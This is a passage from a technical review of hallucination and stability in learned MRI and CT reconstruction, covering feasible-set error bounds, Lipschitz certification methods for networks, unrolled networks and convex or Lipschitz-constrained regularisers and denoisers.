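Earlier average-case bounds involved integrals over an unknown distribution of images, and approximating them by sampling could make the inequality false. The new bound holds exactly for the finite sample. It can help explain why quite different methods often reach almost the same error on a benchmark. However, it was computed for fluorescence microscopy and satellite images, not for MRI or CT.

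The two kernel sizes can lead to different judgements. Suppose that 1% of measurements could equally well come from either of two images 0.5 apart, while every other measurement determines its image. The lower bound on the reconstruction error is then 0.25 in the worst case and 0.0025 on average.

### Transfer of a false detail

Iagaru and colleagues use feasible sets to define hallucination. Under their definition, a method f with one output transfers a detail d of size η onto an image x, for a set V of noise vectors, if three conditions hold. First, the image x + d must be plausible. Second, for every e in V, the output f(Ax + e) must be within η of x + d and at least η from x. Third, for at least one e in V, the output must equal x + d.

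Their main theorem covers methods whose outputs are always plausible and consistent, where "consistent" means that measuring the output again would reproduce the data to within the noise. For η up to half the norm of d, such a method transfers d onto x if and only if both of the following hold:

- for at least one permitted noise vector of the form e − Ad, with e in V, the method reconstructs x + d exactly from its own noisy data;
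- for all noise vectors of the form e − Ad, its error on x + d is at most η.

The proof uses the identity Ax + e = A(x + d) + (e − Ad). The same data can come from a patient whose image x lacks the detail d, with noise e, or from a patient whose image x + d contains it, with noise e − Ad. An output within η of x + d is accurate for the second patient. For the first patient, its error is at least ‖d‖ − η, which is at least η because ‖d‖ ≥ 2η. The theorem can therefore be used to check for hallucinations without knowing which patient produced the data, by testing whether a method is too accurate on x + d.

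A consistent method can transfer a detail d only if ‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε, and if its outputs are also plausible, it never transfers a detail larger than K. But if F_y has diameter D, every consistent method with a single plausible output transfers at least one detail of every size below D/2. The same is true of a method whose outputs are plausible but vary too little with the noise, so making a method more stable does not prevent these transfers.

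"Some detail" here means only that the output is a member of F_y and another member lies at least D/2 away from it. If the patient had looked like that other member, the output would have been wrong. The theorem does not establish how often such patients occur, and V may contain just one noise vector. The theorem also assumes that the output is plausible. A method that returned a blurred average of the possibilities could have a smaller worst error, but the theorem would not cover it because no patient looks like the average.

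### Estimating the kernel size from sample images

A developer can turn these definitions into a calculation before choosing a network:

1. Collect sample images x₁, …, x_N and compute the noise-free data of each.
2. Choose the noise budget ε and a distance between images, for example one that counts only the pixels in a region of interest.
3. For every pair whose data are at most 2ε apart, compute the distance between the images.
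4. Take half of the largest distance. No network can have a smaller worst error on these images.

Iagaru and colleagues do this separately for each measurement y, by collecting all sample images whose data are within the noise of y and computing the diameter of that set. They prove that the estimated diameters converge to the true ones as N grows, if the sampling gives every part of the image class a positive probability. The estimates converge from below, because adding an image can never reduce the diameter. Half of the estimate is therefore a valid lower bound on error, but the estimate gives no upper limit on hallucinations.

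The problem is easy to miss in a finite sample. In MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, no two pictures become identical after blurring and downsampling, so the estimated kernel size without noise is zero even though the operation has a null space. The nearest downsampled pictures are 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so at a noise level of 0.3 or 0.6 some pairs can produce the same data. Networks trained with more noise hallucinated more often.

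The search failed on MRI. The study combined the coil images of more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices into single images of 320 × 320 pixels and simulated eight-fold acceleration with 22 central lines. Even the two slices with the most similar data differed by more than noise, which the study judged by checking whether a U-Net's reconstructions showed details that distinguished them. The collection was too small for such high-dimensional images. The study avoided this problem for satellite images by cutting them into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, since each low-resolution pixel depends only on nearby high-resolution ones. Patches do not help in MRI because every sample depends on the whole image.

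Constructing a pair is more practical than finding one. One method copies a detail from another scan, places it in the region of interest and removes the part that the scanner would measure. In single-coil MRI, this last step means taking the Fourier transform of the detail, setting the sampled values to zero and transforming back. The method then adds the remainder to the image and blends its edges. If the result still looks like a realistic scan with the detail, the measurements do not determine whether the detail is present. If the detail is unrecognisable, the measurements do constrain it.

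They applied this to the brain slices and a U-Net from the fastMRI benchmark. They added blood vessels to one slice, removed some from another, replaced a central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) and added a pineal cyst. The altered scans looked realistic to them, and none of the changes appeared in the U-Net's reconstructions. A larger mass, however, left a substantial trace, and removing that trace changed the mass's appearance so much that a consistent method could not have invented or lost it in its original form.

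For a quantitative test, they made 2,000 pairs of images by swapping central ventricles. They kept 1,686 after discarding pairs whose data differed too much, whose reconstructions were inconsistent, or whose reconstructions differed too much relative to the detail. For each pair, they compared the larger of the U-Net's two errors with a lower bound, which was half the distance between the two images inside a box around the ventricle. The error was rarely as low as the bound, but it was of the same order of magnitude. The U-Net usually reconstructed a ventricle that matched neither image. Its error also sometimes exceeded the full distance between the two images, because a feasible set estimated from only two images omits nearly all feasible images.

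The experiment measures the size of unavoidable errors at an acceleration well above clinical practice. It cannot measure how often they occur, because the researchers constructed the pairs and judged their realism themselves. A radiologist might reject some of the altered scans as anatomically impossible, which would shrink the feasible sets.

### Which images count as possible

All these limits depend on the class of images, and they are useless if that class is too broad or too narrow. If every array of pixels is possible, any non-zero element of the null space can be scaled up without limit, so K is infinite. With this class, any finite error bound requires L ≥ 100 even for the two-pixel scanner, whose null space contains only the zero vector, because the 2η in the inequality becomes negligible for large details. If only the training images are possible, K may be zero, and a network could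 in principle memorise the answers.

A hospital needs a class between these extremes that includes diseases missing from the training set. Iagaru and colleagues imitated this situation by leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. A network trained without noise still reconstructed the missing digits accurately, but one trained with a noise level of 0.6 turned a 4 into a 9 that agreed with the data. Gottschling and colleagues show a similar failure in simulated CT, where a network trained on ellipses erased a small picture of a bird. The bird is not a realistic feature of a patient, but the network also distorted an ellipse next to it, a shape that was in its training data.

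Adding a disease to the class can only increase K. The developer has to decide whether the patients concerned could have that disease, because this cannot be deduced from the properties of A.

### Whether rare cases matter

Gottschling and colleagues argue that the perturbations that damage an unstable network's reconstructions fill whole balls, so random noise has a positive probability of being one of them. They also drew 100 Gaussian noise vectors and selected the most damaging one by eye, which produced a false dark area in an MRI network's reconstruction. Artefacts also appeared when they drew 20 vectors and when they drew only one.

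However, a positive probability can be negligible. In the running MRI example, the noise norm is almost always close to 2.26, so a ball of radius 2.2 around the noise-free data contains practically none of the noisy data. Selecting examples by eye also does not show how often they occur.

If two images x and x' are equally likely, and the noise has standard deviation s in every real measurement, the best possible rule for telling them apart errs with probability Φ(−t/(2s)), where t = ‖A(x − x')‖ and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.01, the error rate is 39% for a detail with the same trace as the artificial tumour, 0.0056, which is little better than guessing, and 0.6% for a detail with a trace of 0.05.

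Setting the budget ε to the norm of thermal noise therefore makes the worst-case kernel size far too pessimistic. With ε = 2.26, any two images count as indistinguishable if their data differ by up to 4.5. Even a 5 × 5 patch that is brighter than its surroundings by the entire brightness range has a trace of only about 3.5, so under this bound noise could hide it. The worst-case calculation is better suited to structured errors, which have a smaller budget. That budget must be below about 0.18, half the lesion's trace, for the data always to distinguish patients with the 5 × 5 lesion from those without it.

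A reconstruction method can have a low average error and still miss a rare disease. Suppose one patient in 100 has a lesion d that leaves no trace in the measurements, and all 100 otherwise have the same image x. Training to minimize mean squared error leads to the output x + 0.01d for everyone. The average error is only 0.02‖d‖, but the patient with the lesion has an error of 0.99‖d‖ and gets an apparently healthy scan. The output x + 0.5d would reduce the worst error to 0.5‖d‖, but it would show a faint false lesion in the 99 healthy patients. The only way to reduce the error for both groups is to measure something that distinguishes them, for example by sampling other k-space lines.

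## Computing a guaranteed bound for a given network

The two-image inequality limits every network, but certifying a particular network requires an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, which depends on the trained weights. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that every network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it may be large. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. Practical methods therefore compute an upper bound, and tighter bounds take longer to compute.

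A very small network shows how the methods differ. ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is a common activation function, the nonlinear step between linear layers. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two ReLU units can compute |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Ten copies in sequence still compute |x|, so the combined network also has a constant of 1.

### The product of layer norms

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which can enlarge a difference by at most the norm ‖W‖, its largest singular value. ReLU never enlarges a difference. For a network with m linear layers, this gives

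L ≤ ‖Wₘ‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

In the small network, W₁ is the column (1, −1) and W₂ is the row (1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the bound is 2, twice the true constant. For ten copies, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the network in the running MRI example had this bound, it would guarantee only that a measurement error of norm 0.1 changes the image by at most 102. The whole image has a norm of about 96, so the bound is vacuous.

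The product of the layer norms is a loose bound because it assumes that each layer most amplifies the direction that the previous layer amplified most. In CT, for example, the filter in filtered back-projection amplifies fine detail and the back-projection weakens it again. For the two-pixel scanner with A = diag(1, 0.01), the inverse equals Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. The two factors have norms of 1 and 10,000, so the product of their norms is 10,000, but the inverse itself has a norm of only 100. Merging neighbouring linear steps before taking norms can therefore tighten the bound.

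A residual block, which computes x + g(x), has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L_g, where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. Instance normalisation, which the fastMRI baseline U-Net applies after its convolutions, divides each channel by its standard deviation. The layer adds a small number, usually 10⁻⁵, to the variance to prevent division by zero. With that value, it can enlarge differences by a factor of about 316 when a channel is nearly uniform, and two such layers multiply the bound by 100,000.

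### Power iteration and spectral normalisation

Written as a matrix, a convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 320 × 320 image has 6.55 million rows and as many columns. Power iteration estimates its norm without storing the matrix:

1. Start with a random image v of length 1.
2. Apply the convolution and then its transpose, which gives WᵀWv.
3. Rescale the result to length 1, call it v, and return to step 2.

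Each round increases the component of v along the direction that W stretches most, relative to the other components, so ‖Wv‖ approaches ‖W‖ from below. An estimate from finitely many rounds may therefore be too small.

Spectral normalisation uses this estimate to enforce a limit during training. After each update, the training program divides every W by its estimated norm, which keeps the product of norms near 1. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (Shukla and Nair, 2026) points out that the few power iterations used in practice do not certify the limit. If every estimate is 1% too low, each layer has a norm of about 1.01, and the product over 30 layers is about 1.35.

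Shukla and Nair compute the norm exactly instead. If the convolution wraps around at the image edges, the Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix Ĥ(ω) for each spatial frequency ω, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The norm of the convolution is the largest singular value of any of these matrices:

‖W‖ = max over ω of σₘₐₓ(Ĥ(ω))

For the 64-channel example, this takes 102,400 decompositions of 64 × 64 matrices. Doing this once after training is practical, but doing it at every update slows training considerably. The calculation must use the size of the final images, not of the training patches. For example, the filter (1, −1) has norm 1.73 on a row of three pixels and 2 on a row of four, because only the longer row includes the frequency that the filter amplifies most. Many networks pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around. The norm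 of a zero-padded convolution is no larger than that of the wrapped convolution on an image enlarged to include the padding, so applying the formula at the enlarged size still gives a valid bound.

Limiting the layer norms can reduce accuracy. Dividing both layers of the small network by √2 changes its output to |x|/2, and according to Ducotterd and colleagues, no ReLU network whose layers all have norm at most 1 can represent |x|. *Memory-efficient model-based deep learning with convergence and robustness guarantees* (2022) reports MRI experiments with two methods that use spectral normalisation. Their learned parts had estimated Lipschitz constants of about 0.7 and 0.4, and both methods reconstructed less accurately than unconstrained networks, whose estimated constants often exceeded 1.

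### Merging layers across the activations

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, obtain a tighter bound from the same matrices. For ReLU, the idea rests on the identity

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|) / 2

If the activation were simply z, the matrices on either side of it would merge into one. If it were |z|, one would have to bound them separately. A network with m layers has m − 1 activations between them, so there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ ways to choose z or |z| for each. The new bound is the average over all these choices. For two layers it is

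L ≤ ½ (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖)

In the small network, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is ½(0 + 2) = 1, which is exact. Ten copies have ten activations and therefore 1,024 choices. Every choice that merges two matrices contributes zero, and the one that merges none contributes 1,024, so the average is again 1. The matrices in other networks do not cancel this completely. In general, the bound lies between the norm of the merged product Wₘ…W₁, which is what L would be without activations, and the product of the separate norms.

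### Interval propagation

Interval propagation gives a bound for inputs near one scan, whereas the bounds so far hold for all inputs. It gives each number in the scan a lower and an upper limit, then computes limits for every unit in the network. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W is the layer's weight matrix, |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and b is the layer's constant offset. At a ReLU, the method applies the function to each limit separately. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

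For x in [−0.1, 0.1], both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie in [0, 0.1], so their sum gets the interval [0, 0.2]. The true range is [0, 0.1] because the two units cannot both be positive, which the calculation does not take into account. From the second copy through the tenth, the input is never negative, so one unit is always off and the interval stays at [0, 0.2].

Splitting the input range tightens the bound. Interval propagation gives the exact output range, [0, 0.1], for each of the halves [−0.1, 0] and [0, 0.1]. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses such splits to certify classification and regression networks against changes described by a few parameters, such as an angle of rotation. Splitting is infeasible when all the measurements can vary independently, because halving the range of each of the 51,200 numbers in the MRI example creates 2⁵¹²⁰⁰ cases.

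In MRI, the intervals also become very wide before they reach the network. Suppose each measured value can change by ±0.01. The inverse Fourier transform makes every pixel a sum over all of these values, so the interval for the real part of a typical pixel is about ±1, the entire brightness range. A perturbation can push one pixel that far, but not all of them at once. Its norm is at most 2.26, so the root-mean-square change over the zero-filled image is at most 0.007. The intervals ignore this joint limit on the pixels, so the network's first layer receives a range that includes almost any picture.

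Some imaging papers use intervals for a different purpose. In *Interval Neural Networks*, Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020) put intervals on the trained weights instead of the measurements, and train them so that the output intervals contain the true pixel values with high probability. They warn that the intervals can grow exponentially in very deep networks, and suggest using them only in the last several layers. In *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020) used them in the last 12 layers of a U-Net for 512 × 512 CT images. When they attacked the network, the change in interval width had a correlation of 0.56 with the change in the image, so the intervals can serve as a warning, but they do not bound what a perturbation can do. The intervals in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification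 and Applications in Imaging* (2022), tested on accelerated MRI, also give no such bound, because their guarantee is statistical and applies to typical images.

### Linear relaxation and exact methods

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose interval propagation has shown that the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Then two straight lines enclose the unit's output:

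0 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For z in [−0.1, 0.1], the upper line is 0.5z + 0.05. In the small network, ReLU(x) is therefore at most 0.5x + 0.05 and ReLU(−x) is at most −0.5x + 0.05. When the program adds these two bounds, the x terms cancel, leaving an upper limit of 0.1. *TorchLean* (2026) likewise notes that linear relaxations capture correlations that intervals miss. It also addresses errors in the verification software by having a checker in the proof language Lean recompute the bounds before accepting them.

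The following table shows what each method proves about the small network's output when x is in [−0.1, 0.1].

| Method | One copy | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Product of layer norms | −0.2 to 0.2 | −102.4 to 102.4 |
| Merging across activations | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Interval propagation | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

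Linear relaxation is not always exact. At z = 0, the upper line in the example is 0.05 above the true value, and such gaps can accumulate when many units are undecided, meaning that they may be on or off. An exact method removes a gap by treating on and off as separate cases. Branch and bound splits on one undecided unit at a time, computes a relaxation for each case and discards the cases that already meet the requirement. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, combining branching with relaxation made complete verification of larger ReLU networks possible. But 100 undecided units can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

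The same case analysis gives an exact local Lipschitz constant. Where the same units stay on, the network is a single matrix plus an offset, and power iteration can estimate the matrix's norm. For x between 0.2 and 0.4, the small network outputs x, so its local constant is 1. For a reconstruction network, the local constant is the largest norm among all the matrices that occur within the perturbation budget. Computing the matrix only at the recorded scan gives no reliable information about the others.

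### Estimates from a search

Many papers report a "Lipschitz constant" found by gradient ascent, which searches for a scan y and a perturbation e that make the ratio ‖f(y + e) − f(y)‖ / ‖e‖ large. Each ratio found this way is only a lower bound on L, so the search cannot certify the network.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) attacked six CT methods on 100 test images, with three perturbation limits and five random starts. They recorded the largest ratio for each method and correctly labeled their results as lower bounds.

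| Method | PSNR without attack (dB) | Largest ratio found |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 30.4 | 15.0 |
| Total variation | 31.6 | 16.5 |
| Learned gradient descent (unrolled) | 34.6 | 30.5 |
| iRadonMap (learned back-projection) | 33.9 | 43.8 |
| U-Net after filtered back-projection | 35.5 | 46.7 |
| Learned primal-dual (unrolled) | 35.7 | 143.4 |

These numbers rule out any certificate below 143 for the learned primal-dual network. They do not prove that filtered back-projection is more stable, since its true constant could be higher than 15. But filtered back-projection is linear, so one can compute its constant directly and see how much the search missed. The attack limited the change in each measurement and maximised the change in the image, not the ratio itself, so it may have missed larger ratios for every method.

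*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) reports "upper and lower bounds" of 12.07 and 1.49 for an MRI network, based on 14,866 pairs of images. These are the largest and smallest ratios in the sample, so even the "upper bound" is only a lower bound on L. The ratios compare changes in the output with changes in the original image, not in the measurements, so they exclude measurement errors that do not correspond to any image.

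### Unrolled networks

An unrolled network reads the measurements again at every step, so an error enters several times. In single-coil MoDL, let d be the Lipschitz constant of the denoiser D, and let δₙ be the change in the image after n iterations when the measurements change by e. The data-consistency step gives each measurement a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and therefore

δₙ₊₁ ≤ d δₙ + ‖e‖ / (1 + λ)

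The next table applies this with λ = 0.25, starting from the zero-filled image, for which δ₀ is at most ‖e‖.

| Denoiser constant d | Bound on L, 8 iterations | Bound on L, 16 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| 1.2 | 17.5 | 88 |
| 2 | 460 | 118,000 |

If d is below 1, the bound never exceeds a fixed limit, which is 8 for d = 0.9. *Equilibrated Zeroth-Order Unrolled Deep Networks for Accelerated MRI* (2021) proves a limit of this kind, 1/(1 − d), for a network that copies the measured samples into the image unchanged. If d is above 1, each extra iteration makes the bound much worse. MoDL's denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it from the image. Even if spectral normalisation held the noise estimator's constant to exactly 1, the general rule for x + g(x) would prove only that d ≤ 2, the case in the last row of the table.

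With several coils, the factor 1/(1 + λ) is replaced by one that is at most 1/(2√λ), which equals 1 for λ = 0.25. This bound assumes that the data-consistency step solves its equations exactly. MoDL's conjugate gradient solver stops after a limited number of iterations, and its result is then not a linear function of the measurements. A complete proof would also have to bound the solver's remaining error.

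Programs written for ordinary networks can handle the repeated input if every layer passes on a copy of the data, but this makes the product of the layers' norms needlessly large. For example, if every layer replaces x with 0.5x + 0.5y, where y is the data and x starts at 0, the network's output never changes by more than y does, however many layers there are. But a layer that also passes on y computes the pair (0.5x + 0.5y, y) and has a norm of 1.14, so the product for 15 layers is 7.5.

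Chouzenoux, Della Valle and Pesquet apply the merged-layer bound to this problem in *Stability Bounds for the Unfolded Forward-Backward Algorithm* (2024). Their network alternates gradient steps on a quadratic objective with steps that apply a fixed convex penalty, and it learns only settings such as the step sizes. A recursion replaces the 2ᵐ⁻¹ terms with about m²/2 matrix norms. They computed bounds for 15 layers and 256 × 256 images in a deblurring problem. With settings typical of trained networks, the bounds exceeded 1 but were much smaller than the product of layer norms. The bound was smaller when the network started from a zero image than when it started from Aᴴy.

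Their formula requires AᴴA and the quadratic penalties to act separately on the same set of image components. Single-coil MRI with a penalty on brightness differences meets this condition if the image wraps around at its edges, because AᴴA and the penalty then act on each spatial frequency separately. The condition generally fails for multi-coil MRI, where coil sensitivities mix the frequencies, and for unrolled networks with a general convolutional denoiser.

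### Image size and current verification software

Linear relaxation takes a lot of computation and memory for whole images. A five-layer denoiser with 64 channels has about 26 million ReLU units for a 320 × 320 image, and eight iterations have 210 million. Expressing one hidden layer in terms of the measurements takes 51,200 coefficients for each of its 6.55 million units, or 1.3 terabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. A program can compute them in batches to save memory, but it must still compute them for every layer, and the bounds loosen with each iteration. Bounding only a single number, such as the response to a lesion template, takes much less computation at the final layer, although the hidden units before it still need bounds. Averaging the network over random noise avoids this unit-by-unit analysis, but the resulting bound holds only with high probability.

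Existing tools for medical images mainly address classification and segmentation, where the output is a label for the image or for each pixel. Verivital's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verification toolbox NNV, covers both tasks and includes code for classifying CT and MRI slices and volumes. The program first checks the original image, then tests the darkest and brightest permitted versions for failures. It starts the computationally intensive analysis only if the label stays the same. Passing these initial tests does not certify robustness, and the full analysis may still return "unknown". All the perturbations, including noise and uneven MRI brightness, apply to a finished image, so the analysis does not cover the reconstruction that produced it.

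A limited search of preprints found no MRI or CT reconstruction network verified with such software. The largest post-training stability bound it found for a related reconstruction problem was Chouzenoux and colleagues' bound for deblurring. For CT, *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning* (Maier, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses products of layer constants for a network built around filtered back-projection, with images of up to 512 × 512 pixels. Its result predicts how the expected error falls as the training set grows, but does not bound the effect of a perturbation on a patient's scan.

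## Learned convex regularisers and constrained denoisers

Bounds computed after training are often too large to be useful. A developer can instead choose a reconstruction method whose stability follows from its mathematical form, and train only the parts that can change without invalidating the proof. Learned priors allow this if the regulariser R is convex or the denoiser has a limited Lipschitz constant.

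### What convexity guarantees

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Suppose R is convex and smooth and already includes its weight λ. Let x₁ and x₂ minimise ½‖Ax − y‖² + R(x) for the data y₁ and y₂. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

Aᵀ(Ax₁ − y₁) + ∇R(x₁) = 0

and the same holds for x₂ and y₂. Subtracting the two equations and taking the inner product with d = x₁ − x₂ gives

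‖Ad‖² + ⟨∇R(x₁) − ∇R(x₂), d⟩ = ⟨Ad, y₁ − y₂⟩

The second term cannot be negative, because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a line. The right-hand side is at most ‖Ad‖ · ‖y₁ − y₂‖. Therefore

‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖

Goujon, Neumayer and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural-Network-Based Convex Regularizer for Inverse Problems*, prove this inequality for the regularisers they train. The inequality limits the difference between the data the scanner would record from the two reconstructions, but not the difference between the reconstructions themselves. In the running MRI example, it does not constrain the unsampled three quarters of k-space.

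The free part can be very unstable. Suppose a scanner measures only the first of two pixels, and R(x) = ½(x₂ − 100x₁)², where x₁ and x₂ now denote the pixels. R is convex, and the minimiser is x₁ = y, x₂ = 100y. If the measurement changes by 0.01, the first pixel changes by 0.01, which satisfies the inequality, but the second changes by 1. If R did not depend on the second pixel at all, any value of that pixel would give a solution.

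When A is invertible, the inequality does bound the image, with L ≤ 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of A. For the earlier two-pixel scanner with A = diag(1, 0.01), the bound is 100, the same constant as plain inversion. Ducotterd and colleagues state the bound using the smallest singular value of AᵀA instead, which would give 10,000 here, but their proof supports the smaller number.

A stronger condition on R also controls the null space. R is μ-strongly convex if R(x) − (μ/2)‖x‖² is still convex, which means that R curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. The second term in the equation above is then at least μ‖d‖², so

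μ‖d‖² ≤ ‖Ad‖ · ‖y₁ − y₂‖ − ‖Ad‖²

The right-hand side is largest when ‖Ad‖ is half of ‖y₁ − y₂‖, where it equals ‖y₁ − y₂‖²/4. This gives

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖ / (2√μ)

The bound holds for every linear A, with or without a null space, and does not depend on the size of the image. At μ = 0.01 it gives L ≤ 5. No smaller constant works for every A, because R(x) = (μ/2)‖x‖² attains the bound when A has a singular value of √μ.

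Adding (μ/2)‖x‖² to any convex regulariser makes it μ-strongly convex but also pulls the image towards zero. If this term is the only regulariser and μ = 0.01, the sampled part of a single-coil MRI image loses about 1% of its brightness, and the second pixel in the scanner with A = diag(1, 0.01) keeps only 1% of its true value.

The two-image inequality also limits μ. Recovering the 5 × 5 lesion exactly requires L ≥ 1.4, so μ cannot exceed about 0.13. The artificial tumour of Gottschling and colleagues requires L ≥ 72, which limits μ to about 0.00005.

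### Plug-and-play with a contractive denoiser

If the plug-and-play iteration with a denoiser D converges, its limit satisfies

x = D(x − αAᵀ(Ax − y))

where α is the step size. Suppose D has a Lipschitz constant of at most K < 1, and take two data vectors with limits x₁ and x₂. With d = x₁ − x₂ again,

‖d‖ ≤ K‖(I − αAᵀA)d + αAᵀ(y₁ − y₂)‖

For a step size between 0 and 2/‖A‖², the matrix I − αAᵀA cannot enlarge d. The right-hand side is then at most K‖d‖ + αK‖A‖ · ‖y₁ − y₂‖, and solving for ‖d‖ gives

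L ≤ αK‖A‖ / (1 − K)

Ducotterd and colleagues derive the same constant in their Proposition 5 by following the two iterations step by step and summing a geometric series. With α = ‖A‖ = 1, the constant is 9 at K = 0.9 and 99 at K = 0.99.

A smaller step also lowers the bound but gives the data less influence on the image. If D multiplies the image by 0.9, the sampled part of a single-coil MRI image keeps 90% of its brightness at α = 1 and only 47% at α = 0.1.

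For single-coil MRI with α = 1, the bound can be much tighter. Here Aᵀ is replaced by the conjugate transpose, and I − AᵀA keeps only the unsampled part of k-space, while Aᵀ(y₁ − y₂) lies in the sampled part. The two terms are perpendicular, so their squared norms add, and ‖d‖² ≤ K²(‖d‖² + ‖y₁ − y₂‖²). This gives L ≤ K/√(1 − K²).

The bound improves further if D is the exact regularisation step for a μ-strongly convex R, meaning that D(z) is the x that minimises ½‖x − z‖² + R(x). Then K ≤ 1/(1 + μ), and the strong-convexity bound applies. The table uses α = ‖A‖ = 1 and sets K = 1/(1 + μ) in the last column.

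| K | Any A and D | Single-coil MRI, any D | Any A, D from a strongly convex R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 22 | 16 |

For a measurement error of norm 0.1 and K = 0.99, the three bounds allow the image to change by up to 9.9, 0.70 and 0.50. The 5 × 5 lesion has a norm of 0.5, so the first bound is far too loose to guarantee that the lesion is preserved, and the last equals the lesion's norm.

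Limiting K restricts what a denoiser can do, even at K = 1. Goujon and colleagues point out that noise can bring two images closer together. Suppose a pixel's true value is 0 in one image and 1 in the other, and noise changes these values to 0.2 and 0.8. A denoiser with K = 1 cannot move them more than 0.6 apart, so it cannot restore both.

Many papers therefore limit the Lipschitz constant of only the part of the network that estimates the noise. As with MoDL's denoiser, the general rule then shows only that the whole denoiser's constant is at most 2, which is too weak to guarantee convergence or stability when A has a null space.

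### Convex-ridge regularisers

Goujon and colleagues replace the pixel differences and fixed penalty of total variation with learned filters and penalties:

R(x) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(wᵢᵀx)

Each wᵢ is a filter at one position in the image, and the profile ψᵢ is a convex function of the filter's response. A function of this form is called a ridge because it varies only in the direction of wᵢ. The gradient is

∇R(x) = Wᵀσ(Wx)

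where the rows of W are the filters and the activations σᵢ are the derivatives of the profiles. This is a network with one hidden layer, and R is convex if every activation is increasing.

ReLU is increasing, but it does not work well in this network because the best activation often rises in the middle and is flat on both sides. Each ReLU unit in Wᵀσ(Wx) contributes a non-negative slope that continues indefinitely to the left or right once it begins, so a sum of these units can be flat on both sides only if it is flat everywhere. On a standard set of 68 photographs with a noise level of 25/255, the ReLU version reached 26.75 dB, compared with 28.12 dB for learned activations and 27.48 dB for total variation.

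The learned activations are linear splines, made of straight segments joined at 21 evenly spaced points called knots. During training, the program computes the differences between successive knot values, replaces negative differences with zero, and sums the results to get new knot values. This makes the activation nondecreasing after every update, so the proof does not depend on how training goes. The program also shifts each activation so that its value at zero is zero, which ensures that the reconstruction problem has a solution.

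Training uses small image patches with added Gaussian noise, either 238,400 patches from 400 photographs or patches of MRI or CT images. It unrolls a few gradient steps of the denoising problem, takes only minutes and does not involve the scanner. For a new scanner, the user adjusts two numbers, the weight of R and a scaling factor for R's input.

Most activations have three segments (flat, rising, flat), so the learned profiles resemble a smoothed absolute value. The regulariser has about 3,000 to 5,000 parameters and is close to classical sparsity methods.

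These regularisers are convex but not strongly convex. Their filters have zero mean, so adding the same brightness to every pixel does not change R. The activations are also flat beyond the outermost knots, so the profiles have no curvature there. For undersampled MRI and sparse-view CT, the guarantee of Goujon and colleagues is therefore the data-fit inequality, which does not limit how much the reconstruction can change in the null space.

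Input-convex networks are deeper convex regularisers. They use convex, increasing activations and non-negative weights in their later layers, which makes the output a convex function of the image. They have many more parameters than shallower regularisers, and each gradient takes longer to compute. Another option is to replace ∇R with a learned monotone operator, which need not be the gradient of any function.

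### Learned splines in 1-Lipschitz denoisers

Ducotterd and colleagues use linear splines to improve the denoiser in plug-and-play reconstruction. They limit the Lipschitz constant of every activation and linear layer to 1, so the constant of the whole network is also at most 1.

Each spline can rise and fall, but its slope must stay between −1 and 1. To enforce this, the program limits the differences between successive knot values, sums them to get new knot values, and shifts these to restore the original average. A penalty on changes in slope favours splines with few segments.

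The denoiser has eight convolutional layers with 64 channels. The convolutions are orthogonal, so they preserve Euclidean length, and stacking them does not shrink the signal as it can with spectral normalisation. After training, the activations had only 1.2 to 1.4 effective segments on average. Most activations had become straight lines, which indicates that the network needs few nonlinear units but works better when training determines where they are.

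In single-coil MRI with the same size, acceleration and noise level as the running example, the spline network reached 31.54 dB on 99 knee images, compared with 29.97 dB for the same design with ReLU and 27.55 dB for zero-filling. The gap between the two networks comes mainly from the activation functions, since the ReLU network had slightly more channels to make up for the splines' extra parameters.

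A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough for the plug-and-play bound, which needs K < 1. The tested denoisers satisfy a different condition. Ducotterd and colleagues mix the network N with its input:

D(x) = βN(x) + (1 − β)x

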